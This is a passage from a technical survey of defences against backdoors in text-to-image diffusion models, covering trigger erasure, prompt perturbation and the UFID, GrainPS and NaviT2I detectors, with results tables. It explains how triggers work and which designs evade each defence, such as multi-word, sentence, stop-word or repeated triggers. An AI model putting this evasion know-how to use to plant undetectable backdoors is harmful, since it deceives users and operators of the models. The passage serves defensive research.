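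### Erasing the trigger

T2IShield removes a trigger with existing concept editing methods. The edit makes the model treat the trigger like an empty prompt, so that it contributes nothing to the picture. Wang and colleagues compared two such methods, which edit different parts of the model.

The first, UCE, comes from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, who designed it for removing artists' styles, reducing bias and suppressing nudity. It changes the cross-attention matrices W_k and W_v. For each of them it finds the new matrix W that minimises

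Σ_(i in E) ‖W cᵢ − W_old c∅‖² + Σ_(j in P) ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

where W_old is the original matrix, E the set of text vectors to edit, c∅ the vector of the empty prompt, and P a set of vectors that should keep their old output. The first sum makes the trigger behave like an empty prompt and the second protects everything else. The minimum has an exact formula, so no training is necessary.

Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, edit the text encoder instead. They developed the method for updating facts, for example to make "the President of the United States" produce a picture of a new president. It treats one matrix W in one layer of the encoder as a lookup table that returns a value for each key, and changes a single entry:

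Ŵ = W + Λ (A⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((A⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here k is the key for the phrase to edit, averaged over several prompts that contain it, and v is the new value. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix A summarises keys from ordinary Wikipedia text, and using its inverse in the update reduces the edit's effect on them. An optimiser chooses v to bring the encoder's summary of the phrase close to that of the desired replacement and keep it away from those of unrelated sentences. The edit changes 0.24% of the model's parameters. In T2IShield the phrase is the trigger and the replacement is the empty prompt.

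Wang and colleagues edited 16 triggers, eight for each attack, and tested each on 100 triggered prompts. They measured the attack success rate and used CLIP to measure how similar the edited model's picture was to the picture for the same prompt without the trigger. The similarity score would be low if a defence stopped the attack only by ruining the picture. The table shows their figures averaged for each attack.

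| Measure | Attack | No edit | UCE | ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Rickrolling | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attack success rate | VillanDiffusion | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Similarity to the clean picture | Rickrolling | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Similarity to the clean picture | VillanDiffusion | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Over all 16 triggers, ReFACT cut the attack success rate from 0.97 to 0.01 and raised the similarity from 0.52 to 0.85. UCE took 5 seconds per edit against ReFACT's 63, but its images hardly became more like the clean ones. Wang and colleagues describe UCE as stopping the attacks while spoiling the images, but in their own results three VillanDiffusion triggers ("coffee", "mignneko" and "kitty") still worked every time after the edit.

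They suggest that ReFACT did better because triggers are often meaningless tokens, which are easier to represent in the text encoder than in cross-attention. For Rickrolling, the reason is probably simpler. The altered encoder corrupts the vectors of every word in a triggered prompt, so fixing only how the denoiser processes the trigger cannot restore the other words. ReFACT acts inside the encoder, before the corruption is complete. With VillanDiffusion, ReFACT leaves the backdoor in the denoiser and only cuts the connection between the trigger and the denoiser.

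The figure of 99% of triggers disabled applies only to triggers that the earlier stages have already found. Neither measure covers clean prompts, so the experiment does not show what happens to words such as "coffee" or "kitty" when a user means them literally. A model that treats "coffee" as an empty prompt presumably stops drawing coffee. Arad and colleagues report that their edits sometimes affect related concepts, although 90 edits in a row worked almost as well as single ones, which is encouraging for a defender who finds several triggers. Closed-form editing, the family that includes UCE, still has this spillover problem in 2026. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline and notes that such methods vary in how well they spare unrelated features.

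### Three assumptions and the attacks that break them

The covariance classifier was trained and tested on the same two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. To check how much this helped, Wang and colleagues trained on one attack and tested on the other. A covariance classifier trained only on VillanDiffusion found 67.6% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts, against 85.8% after training on both. The norm test, which has only a threshold to set, transferred better, with an F1 of 94.7% on Rickrolling when the threshold was set using VillanDiffusion alone. These results are limited evidence about other kinds of attack, because Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion both produce a target that takes over the picture.

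Assimilation itself depends on that assumption, and Rickrolling can violate it. One variant of the attack changes only one attribute of the picture. Struppek and colleagues trained it to reproduce the vectors of the user's own prompt with a single word swapped. The other words therefore keep nearly their usual vectors, so there is little reason to expect their maps to merge.

In a 2025 follow-up, the T2IShield team ran both tests, with the original settings, on five attacks. F1 scores remained high on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, at 80% to 98%. On EvilEdit, the norm test scored only 7.8% and the covariance test 1.7%. On BadT2I, with an object as the target, they scored 22.2% and 0%. A better threshold would not have fixed this, since the AUROC on both attacks was between 0.50 and 0.64, close to chance. EvilEdit rewrites the keys and values for a single phrase, so the rest of the prompt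 can keep its normal maps. Local targets, such as a corner patch, also leave little for the tests to detect.

The halving search assumes that one half of the prompt contains the whole trigger. This holds for a single character or word, which is what Wang and colleagues tested, but EvilEdit's trigger is "beautiful cat", and neither word does anything unusual alone. A search that continues down to one token eventually separates the two words, finds that neither half produces the target, and dismisses the prompt as a false alarm. Stopping at two words would help only when no cut separates the pair, which is the case for four of its seven possible positions in an eight-word prompt. Cutting between tokens instead of words can also split a single made-up word. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) classes VillanDiffusion's invented word as a trigger of several tokens, alongside a version of BadT2I that uses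 the sentence "I like this photo."

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which includes T2IShield among its baselines, uses a stricter measure for this stage, counting a search as successful only if it identifies every token of the trigger. The halving search would fail on a trigger that is a sentence pattern, as in *Trigger without Trace* (2025), because cutting the sentence destroys the pattern.

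## 2024: altering the prompt at random

T2IShield has to find a trigger before it can disable it. Another defence from the same year changes every prompt slightly, without looking for a trigger first. The change is meant to break any trigger while keeping the prompt's meaning. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) called this textual perturbation in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, and later papers often shorten it to TPD.

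The program alters the prompt just before it reaches the text encoder. This takes little text processing, whereas T2IShield's tests can't run until the picture is finished.

### The steps in order

The program makes its changes in a fixed order:

1. It replaces look-alike letters. A dictionary maps non-Latin characters to the 52 upper-case and lower-case English letters they resemble, so a Cyrillic o becomes a Latin o.
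2. It changes whole words, either by substituting synonyms or by translating part of the prompt. Synonyms come from a collection of word vectors in which words with similar meanings lie close together. Translation models can put words into about a dozen languages, so "white cat" may become "white gato".
3. It deletes, inserts or swaps letters at random, so "beautiful car" may become "beautful car".

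The order makes sense because a list of English synonyms is unlikely to contain a word with a Cyrillic letter in it. Only the last two steps involve chance, since the dictionary treats each look-alike letter it contains the same way every time.

Chew and colleagues built the program on *TextAttack* (2020), a toolkit for altering text to fool language models or to give them more varied training data. The defender can set the share of words to change and the maximum distance between a word's vector and its replacement's. The program normally leaves stop words such as "the" and "of" alone and does not alter the same word twice. The distance limit probably does little to restrict misspellings, because a word like "beautful" is unlikely to have a vector.

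### Results on Stable Diffusion v1.4

Chew and colleagues planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4 using three attacks with two triggers each. For Rickrolling, the triggers were an Oriya and an Armenian letter that look like a Latin o, and the targets were the phrases "A lightning strike" and "A blue boat on the water". VillanDiffusion linked "latte coffee" and "mignneko" to a picture of a cat. Textual Inversion linked "beautiful car" and "[V]" to four photographs of a chow chow dog. They used a CLIP model to check whether each generated picture showed the target.

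All six runs included the look-alike dictionary. The table shows the other steps in each run, the share of words the program was set to change, and the results without and with the defence.

| Attack and trigger | Other steps | Share of words | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Oriya letter | letter edits | 0.5 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 41.36 → 31.25 |
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | letter edits | 0.5 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 41.36 → 31.25 |
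| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | letter edits, no limits | 1 | 0.99 → 0.28 | 28.92 → 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | synonyms, letter edits | 1 | 1.00 → 0.30 | 38.67 → 26.12 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | letter edits | 1 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 37.97 → 31.13 |
| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | letter edits | 1 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 41.85 → 31.07 |

The defence stopped four of the six triggers completely and left VillanDiffusion working in a little under a third of cases. Chew and colleagues chose separate settings for each attack, and for each VillanDiffusion trigger, to preserve more of the prompt's meaning. A real defender does not know which attack to expect. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that using the same settings for everything would be more realistic, and leave the search for such settings to future work. None of the six runs used translation.

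The result for Rickrolling came from the dictionary, which turns the trigger into an ordinary o before any random step begins. A program with the dictionary alone should do just as well. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences on diffusion models, confirms the dictionary's importance. It tested the defence with synonyms only, and Rickrolling's success rate was 96.8% without the defence and 100% with it. The synonyms lowered the success rate of Textual Inversion from 88.7% to 40.0% and that of EvilEdit from 61.1% to 45.0%. For BadT2I, whose trigger is an invisible zero-width space, the rate rose from 40.3% to 83.3% for no obvious reason. A dictionary of look-alikes would probably not help there, since a zero-width space does not look like any letter.

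### What the FID figures show

The FID fell by 6 to 13 points in all six runs, which, taken literally, means that altering the prompts made the pictures more realistic. Chew and colleagues conclude only that the damage to the prompts' meaning is acceptable.

The FID cannot support even that. They computed it on 3,000 clean captions from CelebA-Dialog, a collection of celebrity portraits with descriptions of the faces. The score does not depend on which caption produced which picture, so shuffling the pictures among the captions would not change it. If a caption describes a man who is not smiling and the altered prompt produces a smiling woman, the picture is still a plausible celebrity portrait and hardly affects the score.

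The figures show that the defended models still drew realistic faces, but not why the score improved. Chew and colleagues do not report running the same altered captions through a clean model, which would have helped to separate the effect of the defence from any damage the backdoor had done to ordinary portraits. Portrait captions are also an easy test, because they rarely contain proper names, unusual objects or words that should appear in the picture.

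### Two explanations

Chew and colleagues explain the results in two ways, depending on which part of the model the attack changes.

For Rickrolling and Textual Inversion, which tamper with the text side of the model, Chew and colleagues collected the vectors of the trigger, the target, altered versions of the trigger and every word in the encoder's vocabulary. They plotted these in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. Before the Textual Inversion attack, "beautiful car" lay close to variants such as "beautiful automobile". Afterwards it lay next to "chow chow", and its old neighbours had not moved with it. Replacing the trigger with one of its old neighbours therefore gives the denoiser a description of a car again.

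This fits "beautiful car" well, but Rickrolling less well. In their plot for Rickrolling, the trigger letter, its Latin replacement and the target sentence all lay well apart before the attack, so the Latin o was never a close neighbour of the trigger. The replacement works because the attack moved only the trigger, whatever the distance between the two characters. Textual Inversion may also have a more mechanical explanation. The attack stores the trigger as a new dictionary entry, which the encoder uses only if the text matches it exactly. "Beautiful car" does not match, so the encoder reads it as ordinary text. A plot also doesn't measure how far an altered prompt must move to be safe, which matters because an attack can move a trigger's neighbours along with it. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, responds to that problem by rewriting whole prompts to leave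 the affected region.

The other explanation concerns VillanDiffusion, which leaves the text encoder, and therefore its embeddings, unchanged. Chew and colleagues compared attention maps for "The man looks serious with no smile in his face. mignneko" and the same prompt ending in "migneko". The correctly spelled trigger took over the maps of the other words, the assimilation effect that T2IShield relies on, but the misspelled one did not. On this account, altering the prompt works as a defence because the trigger can no longer take over the attention maps.

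They found no assimilation in Textual Inversion, where each word's map covered the right part of the picture even with the trigger present. T2IShield is therefore unlikely to detect that attack. The attention explanation also cannot apply to Textual Inversion, because there is no capture for the defence to prevent. For VillanDiffusion, the maps may only reflect what the model draws. When it draws a man instead of the target cat, its attention maps will naturally look like those of a man.

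Neither explanation accounts for the 28% and 30% of cases in which VillanDiffusion still worked. The program was set to change every word, so it should rarely have left the trigger unchanged. Some altered triggers probably still work. The encoder splits an invented word like "mignneko" into fragments, and deleting a single letter can leave some of those fragments intact. The resulting vectors may be close enough to the originals for the denoiser to respond.

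### How often a trigger escapes

Random changes are more likely to miss the trigger when the defender alters only some of the words to protect the meaning of clean prompts. The defender does not know where the trigger is, so the program may alter harmless words instead. Gao and colleagues describe this as the method's basic weakness. In their 2025 tests on poisoned training sets, the method often left the backdoor working.

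A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose the program alters each word independently with probability p, and any alteration breaks the trigger.

- A one-word trigger survives with probability 1 − p.
- If the trigger consists of k words and needs all of them intact, each must escape, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.
- If a one-word trigger appears r times in the prompt and any copy is enough, the program has to hit every copy. It does so with probability pʳ, so the trigger survives with probability 1 − pʳ.

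With p = 0.5, this gives the following survival rates. They are an illustration, not measurements of any attack.

| Number (k or r) | k words, all needed | r copies, any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Long triggers are therefore easier to break, whereas T2IShield's halving search works best on a single word. Repeating a trigger makes it harder to remove. No value of p both removes triggers reliably and leaves clean prompts intact. Raising p to 0.9 would cut the chance that any of three copies survives to 27%, but the program would also change nine words out of ten in every clean prompt. Lowering p to 0.1 leaves a clean ten-word prompt untouched about 35% of the time, but a one-word trigger survives 90% of the time.

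The actual program changes a fixed share of the words, so the draws are not quite independent. If it changes five words in a ten-word prompt, two given words both stay intact 22% of the time, compared with 25% for independent draws. The exemption for stop words matters more, because p is zero for those words however high the defender sets the share. A trigger made up of stop words would therefore survive the word and letter steps every time.

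Repeated attempts add to the risk. If a trigger gets through 28% of the time, as "latte coffee" did, and a user asks for four pictures, each with a fresh alteration of the prompt, the chance that at least one shows the target is 1 − 0.72⁴, or about 73%. This would be enough for a dataset's owner checking a suspect model for a watermark, since the owner can type the trigger as often as necessary. For a user who wants to avoid the target, the defence makes bad pictures less frequent but doesn't rule them out.

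### The price for clean prompts

The program cannot detect which prompts contain a trigger, so it processes all of them and can spoil harmless ones. A person's name has no synonym, and a letter edit may turn it into a different name or into nonsense. A user who asks for a shop sign with the word "OPEN" on it needs that exact spelling. Replacing a technical term or an artist's name loses the specific meaning or style the user wanted. The look-alike dictionary does less damage, but it would garble a prompt in Russian or Greek by turning some of its letters into Latin ones. A user may also have typed a foreign letter on purpose, because a single one can steer even a clean model towards the culture that uses the script.

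Letter edits are especially risky in short words. "Beautful" is still recognisable, but one changed letter turns "cat" into "car" and "pen" into "pan". Chew and colleagues gave these examples in 2025 to explain a poor result for their earlier method. Against EvilEdit with the trigger "mb pen", the attack's success rate was still 63% as measured by CLIP and 32% as measured by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The FID on clean prompts rose from 12.05 without a defence to 85.11, although they had described the loss of quality as minimal in 2024.

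A separate test compared each picture with its prompt, which the FID does not do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (later retitled *Trigger without Trace*), ran all three steps with the same share of words and distance limit that the defence's inventors had used for "mignneko". Rickrolling's success rate fell to 0% and VillanDiffusion's to 28%, close to the 2024 results. For clean prompts, however, the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt dropped from 23.41 to 13.27, and a similar score from another network, BLIP, dropped from 60.84 to 3.26, so many of the pictures probably had little to do with their prompts. Zhang and colleagues were presenting an attack and had an interest in making the defence look impractical, but their settings were no harsher than those behind one of the 2024 successes.

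Synonyms alone may do less harm, though the evidence conflicts. *BackdoorDM* had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about whether pictures from clean prompts contained what the prompts described. The share of positive answers changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point for each of four attacks. But for VillanDiffusion with "latte coffee", the synonym step raised the FID from 28.81 to about 139. Chew and colleagues, using letter edits instead of synonyms, saw the FID improve from a similar 28.92 to 22.73.

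## 2024–2025: changing the prompt slightly and watching the response

Textual perturbation alters every prompt before sending it to the model, so it also degrades the images generated from clean prompts. Three detectors from 2024 and 2025 alter the prompt only as a test. They compare the model's response to the original prompt with its responses to altered copies, and if they find nothing suspicious, the user gets the image generated from the original. The output for a clean prompt is therefore unchanged unless the detector flags it by mistake. STRIP had earlier applied the same idea to classifiers.

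| Detector | Change to the prompt | Response it measures | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | adds random phrases | how alike the finished pictures are | prompts and pictures |
| GrainPS | pairs each word with each object word | keys and values in cross-attention | weights |
| NaviT2I | hides one token at a time | neuron outputs in the first denoising step | weights and activations |

All three only sort prompts, and the backdoor stays in the model.

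### UFID: adding words and comparing pictures

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, designed a detector for someone who sees only prompts and finished pictures, such as the customer of a hosted service. It works as follows:

1. It adds a random phrase, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", to the end of the prompt, and repeats this with other phrases.
2. The model draws a picture for each version.
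3. A CLIP image network turns each picture into a vector, and UFID computes the cosine similarity S of every two vectors.
4. UFID treats the pictures as the points of a graph and the similarities as weights on the lines between them. It computes the graph density D and flags the prompt if D exceeds a threshold.

For M pictures y₁ to y_M, four by default, the density is

D = Σ_(m<n) S(yₘ, yₙ) / (M(M − 1))

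D is half the average similarity because the divisor is twice the number of pairs. The halving makes no difference if the threshold is on the same scale. In an invented example, the prompt contains VillanDiffusion's trigger and all four pictures show the same cat, with a similarity of 0.95 for each pair. The six similarities add up to 5.7, so D is 5.7/12, or 0.475. Four pictures from a clean prompt about a bird, each generated with a different intruding phrase, might have similarities of 0.6, which gives a D of 0.3.

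Guan and colleagues set the threshold with 20 clean prompts. They generate a picture for each, compute every picture's average similarity to the others and use the highest average. The detector, however, compares pictures from variants of a single prompt that share most of their words. Pictures from variants of a clean prompt are probably more alike than pictures of unrelated things, so the threshold may be too low when the 20 prompts cover varied subjects. The mismatch would hardly show with celebrity portraits, one of the two collections they used for text-to-image models, because those pictures all look similar anyway.

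The test rests on a causal argument. With a clean prompt, the text causes the picture, so changing the text changes the picture. With a triggered prompt, Guan and colleagues treat the attacker as a confounder, or common cause, who both puts the trigger in the input and ties the target to it inside the model. This opens a second route from input to picture, which they argue is so strong that the ordinary one hardly matters. Extra words act only on the ordinary route, so the target still appears.

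The assumption that the ordinary route in the causal diagram hardly matters fits VillanDiffusion, which makes the model produce one fixed picture. It does not fit EvilEdit, where the other words in the prompt still determine where the zebra stands and what surrounds it. The diagram cannot establish whether the assumption holds for a given attack.

### What UFID's lower bound assumes

Guan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much more varied clean pictures are than triggered ones. The proof concerns models that generate pictures from noise without a prompt:

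1. Clean pictures follow one Gaussian distribution with spread σ_c, and triggered pictures follow another with spread σ_b.
2. Perturbing the starting noise raises its variance from 1 to ρ². The spread of the pictures then falls to 1/ρ² of what it was.
3. By assumption, σ_c ≥ σ_b + ρ². Dividing by ρ² shows that the two spreads still differ by at least 1 after the perturbation.
4. The length of a random Gaussian vector has known upper and lower limits. Applying them to the distance between two clean pictures, x₁ and x₂, and between two triggered ones, x₃ and x₄, gives

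E(‖x₁ − x₂‖ − ‖x₃ − x₄‖) ≥ (N(σ_c − σ_b) − σ_b) / √(N + 1)

where N is the number of values in a picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them, so the right-hand side is positive as soon as σ_c exceeds σ_b by more than one part in 3,072. The bound therefore amounts to little more than the statement that clean pictures vary more if they vary more. The third step assumes the gap that a defender would like to see proved, and for a backdoor that swaps one object and leaves everything else free, σ_b can be about as large as σ_c.

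The other assumptions are also demanding. Modelling clean pictures with a single Gaussian treats them all as variations on one average picture, and Guan and colleagues leave more general cases to future work. The second step needs a denoiser that predicts noise perfectly, even at strengths not used in training. The proof sets ρ² to 2, which adds as much noise as was already there, while the program adds noise with a weight of only 0.01. The proof also doesn't cover adding a phrase, which is what UFID does with text-to-image models.

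### Where UFID works and where it fails

On models without prompts, UFID's AUROC was between 96% and 100%. Guan and colleagues also tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using captions from the celebrity portraits and from a Pokémon collection. The AUROC was 96% and 94% respectively on VillanDiffusion, 90% and 91% on the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, and 87% on the version that changes one attribute. It was lowest on personalisation, at 82% and 81%. Replacing the image network, CLIP, with a similar one trained to classify photographs lowered the AUROC on VillanDiffusion with Pokémon captions from 94% to 64%.

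BadT2I's object backdoor was harder still to detect. The bicycles it draws in place of motorbikes are as varied as clean pictures, and Guan and colleagues found that the density scores of clean and triggered prompts were almost indistinguishable. They added a second score, which rises when the picture matches the prompt poorly by CLIP's measure. With both scores, the AUROC on 100 prompts written by ChatGPT was 94% for swapped objects, 90% for patches and 86% for styles.

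*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind Anti-Backdoor Learning) gives reason to doubt this repair. It tested CLIP's match between picture and prompt as a detector on its own, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 and prompts written like photo captions. The detector's F1 against BadT2I was 56% for objects, 50% for patches and 38% for styles. One changed object barely moves a similarity score for the whole picture. The paper did not test the two scores in combination, so the repair may still help somewhat.

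They also re-tested UFID without the second score. It raised no false alarms on VillanDiffusion, but its average false alarm rate over eight attacks was 48.8%. That average is best read as "about half", because some of the figures behind it are inconsistent. For example, the recall of 100%, false alarm rate of 60% and precision of 79.6% given for Rickrolling cannot all hold in a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. Li and colleagues also plotted the vectors of pictures from triggered prompts and their variants. The vectors stayed close together when the backdoor's target was a fixed image but scattered when it was a swapped object.

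### GrainPS: comparing an object word with its meaning

A detector for swapped objects has to look at something smaller than the whole picture. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, look at individual object words, such as "cat" or "people". (They are not the Xu and colleagues of the CLIP-guided defence for classifiers.) In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" produce very similar keys and values in the cross-attention layers. EvilEdit drives them far apart. Xu and colleagues call this semantics misalignment, and they observed it in Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and personalisation too. Their detector, GrainPS, searches for it in four steps:

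1. A language tool labels each word's part of speech and picks out the object words. GrainPS pairs every word with every object word. "Beautiful cat walking among people" has five words and two objects, which makes ten pairs.
2. For each pair, GrainPS feeds the pair and the object word separately through the text encoder and then through the matrices W_k and W_v of every cross-attention layer. It averages the cosine similarity of the two results over the layers.
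3. It subtracts the similarity that BERT, an ordinary language model, gives the same pair and word. The difference is the semantics alignment score.
4. It counts how often a word's score falls below −0.29, and counts twice if the word stands next to the object. At a count of 2, GrainPS flags the prompt and names the word as the likely trigger.

Xu and colleagues write that the count must exceed 2, but then a prompt with one object could never raise the alarm, so they presumably mean it must reach 2.

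BERT is there because some innocent words change an object's meaning a lot. A motorcycle store is quite unlike a store in general, and BERT registers that as well, so the subtraction removes most of the effect. A trigger changes the meaning only inside the backdoored model, where BERT cannot see it. These invented scores illustrate the difference:

| Pair | Similarity in cross-attention | Similarity in BERT | Alignment score | Below −0.29? |
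|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fluffy cat" | 0.85 | 0.92 | −0.07 | no |
| "motorcycle store" | 0.55 | 0.78 | −0.23 | no |
| "beautiful cat" as a trigger | 0.45 | 0.93 | −0.48 | yes |

Xu and colleagues set the threshold by averaging the lowest 5% of the scores that 1,000 clean photo captions received on a model they trusted. The number of captions hardly mattered, as the threshold was −0.291 with 10 captions and −0.276 with 10,000.

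For the main experiment, they trained six backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 per attack and tested each on 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts. The last column below is an estimate from their precision and recall.

| Attack | UFID, F1 | T2IShield, F1 | GrainPS, F1 | GrainPS, implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 74.1% | 87.7% | 96.7% | 1% |
| VillanDiffusion | 98.4% | 73.7% | 93.1% | 6% |
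| Personalisation | 11.1% | 20.4% | 88.4% | 9% |
| EvilEdit | 5.9% | 36.0% | 86.9% | 17% |

GrainPS was weakest on EvilEdit, where it flagged about one clean prompt in six. UFID still did best on VillanDiffusion, whose fixed output image suits it. On EvilEdit, UFID flagged 3.2% of triggered prompts in this test and 66.7% in the re-test by Li and colleagues, where it also flagged 38% of clean prompts. The two tests evidently used very different thresholds, but no threshold would have helped, because the density does not separate triggered prompts from clean ones.

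GrainPS also identifies the trigger during detection. On EvilEdit, its F1 for trigger identification was 83.6%, against 0% for T2IShield's binary search. That score fell to 73.7% without the counting rule and to 79.4% without the BERT correction.

Xu and colleagues did not test GrainPS on BadT2I or on any backdoor that adds a patch or a style. A patch in the corner need not move any object word away from its meaning, so GrainPS may have nothing to detect. A trigger that works only as a whole sentence would also be hard to catch, because each pair contains just one word besides the object. Li and colleagues include GrainPS in their comparison, but its figures match the original ones and its BadT2I entries are blank, so their table does not show whether GrainPS can detect these backdoors.

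GrainPS reportedly takes 11.8 seconds per prompt, compared with 13.1 for T2IShield and 18.7 for UFID. It needs only the text encoder and some matrix multiplications, so it should be much faster than that. The figure may include the time to generate the image afterwards.

### NaviT2I: hiding one token at a time

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces NaviT2I, a detector designed to work regardless of the kind of backdoor target. Zhai had earlier led the work on BadT2I, one of the attacks that T2IShield and UFID miss. NaviT2I measures how neuron activations in the denoiser change when one token is removed from the prompt.

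They began with a rough measure from software testing, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. In four backdoored models, hiding the trigger changed this share more than hiding an ordinary token did, especially in the first denoising steps. With Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, hiding an ordinary word from a triggered prompt changed almost nothing, as UFID's causal argument would predict. With BadT2I and EvilEdit, it did change the neurons' outputs, because the ordinary words still shape the picture.

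In a second experiment, Zhai and colleagues gave the model a triggered prompt for the first few of 50 steps and a clean one for the rest, and also tried the reverse order. The picture followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt had fewer steps.

They support this with a theorem. For two prompts c and c′, the predictions of an ideal denoiser differ by at most

‖ε(x_t, t, c) − ε(x_t, t, c′)‖ ≤ O((1/α) · exp(−1/(2σ_t²)))

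where x_t is the noisy picture at step t and σ_t² measures how much noise it contains. The number α is a floor on the probability of any picture given any prompt, so no prompt makes a picture impossible or certain. Late in the process σ_t² is small, and the bound shrinks very fast. The intuition is that a nearly finished picture already shows what it is, so the prompt has little left to decide.

The proof assumes an ideal denoiser that has learned a finite set of images perfectly, unlike a real one. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that early differences are large or that triggers stand out in them. It is a reason to skip late steps, but the evidence for measuring at the first step comes from experiments. When Zhai and colleagues measured at later steps instead, detection got worse.

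The detector works as follows:

1. It takes the K tokens of the prompt that are not stop words and makes K copies, each with one of these tokens replaced by padding.
2. It runs one denoising step on the original and on each copy, always from the same starting noise.
3. For each copy, it measures how far the outputs of every layer have moved from the original's. The sum over all layers is δ(c, cₖ), where c is the prompt and cₖ the copy without token k. For an attention layer, this is the average absolute difference between the two outputs. For a convolutional layer, which processes the picture region by region, NaviT2I first averages each channel over the whole picture.
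4. It divides by the distance between the text vectors T of the two versions, because a token that carries more meaning naturally causes a larger change:

Vₖ = δ(c, cₖ) / ‖T(c) − T(cₖ)‖

5. It compares the largest value with the typical one. V′ contains the values below the 75th percentile, so that the trigger does not inflate the average:

Score = max(V) / mean(V′)

In an invented example, a prompt's six tokens have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The 75th percentile is about 1.18, the four values below it average 1.0, and the score is 4.0. If the last value were 1.3 instead, the score would be 1.3.

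NaviT2I sets its threshold using only clean prompts. Zhai and colleagues score a set of them, fit a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and flag any prompt that scores above μ + 1.2σ. A defender therefore does not need to know what kind of backdoor to expect, whereas T2IShield's thresholds came from examples of known attacks. But 11.5% of values in a true Gaussian lie above μ + 1.2σ, so NaviT2I should flag about one clean prompt in nine. Li and colleagues measured a similar average false alarm rate of 9.3%.

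### Results and cost of NaviT2I

Zhai and colleagues tested T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I against eight backdoors. The table gives the AUROC on Stable Diffusion v1.5. For most attacks, the prompts came from Flickr photo captions. The prompts for personalisation and EvilEdit had to mention a car or a cat, and for these two attacks the researchers kept only triggered prompts on which the backdoor had worked.

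| Backdoor | T2IShield, norm | T2IShield, covariance | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 98.8% | 96.8% | 66.8% | 99.9% |
| Rickrolling, style only | 55.5% | 73.0% | 44.7% | 99.6% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | 59.0% | 62.8% | 47.8% | 97.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence | 54.5% | 50.9% | 53.4% | 95.1% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | 80.0% | 87.0% | 84.7% | 99.4% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 87.8% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 99.7% |
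| Personalisation | 64.1% | 68.0% | 67.3% | 99.7% |
| EvilEdit | 54.6% | 57.3% | 44.5% | 84.5% |
| Average | 69.3% | 74.4% | 63.0% | 97.0% |

NaviT2I and UFID had their lowest scores on EvilEdit, and both versions of T2IShield had theirs on BadT2I's sentence trigger. On a second set of captions, from MS-COCO, with Stable Diffusion v1.4, NaviT2I averaged 96.3% and again scored lowest on EvilEdit, at 85.5%.

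NaviT2I works less well in practice than an AUROC of 85% suggests. With the fitted threshold, it classified 71.7% of the EvilEdit prompts correctly in the MS-COCO test. If it flagged about 11% of the clean prompts, it must have found only about 55% of the triggered ones. Li and colleagues measured a recall of 62% on EvilEdit and an F1 of 68.9%. In the re-tests for *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, NaviT2I caught just 22.2%. These tests used different prompts, which may explain some of the spread, but none suggests that NaviT2I detects EvilEdit reliably. On BadT2I's patch, by contrast, Li and colleagues confirmed the good result, with an F1 of 92.9%.

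Measuring how the response changes when a token is hidden works much better here than measuring the response to the original prompt alone. Zhai and colleagues also tried BadAct, a detector for text classifiers that looks for unusual activation values without hiding any token. Its AUROC on BadT2I was 2.0%, so it ranked almost every triggered prompt as more normal than the clean ones. They found that activations for BadT2I's triggered prompts clustered more tightly than those for clean prompts, so a search for outliers picks out the clean prompts instead.

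NaviT2I is also the cheapest of the three detectors in that comparison. An MS-COCO caption has about six tokens that are not stop words, so the test takes about seven runs of the denoiser. A full picture takes 50 runs, and UFID's four pictures take 200. On one graphics card the times per prompt were:

- 1.2 seconds for NaviT2I
- 7.4 seconds for T2IShield
- 33.0 seconds for UFID

NaviT2I finishes before the model generates an image, so an operator who refuses a prompt avoids that computation. However, longer prompts take more computation to check. A list of 40 style keywords would need about 41 runs, nearly as many as generating an image.

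Most of this evidence comes from models with a U-Net. Zhai and colleagues also planted Rickrolling backdoors in Stable Diffusion v3.5, which uses a transformer as its denoiser. NaviT2I's AUROC was 99.9% when the target replaced the whole prompt and 82.8% when it changed only the style. UFID's AUROCs were 48.3% and 54.5%, respectively. T2IShield could not run because it reads attention maps from a U-Net.

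### How the designers attacked their own detectors

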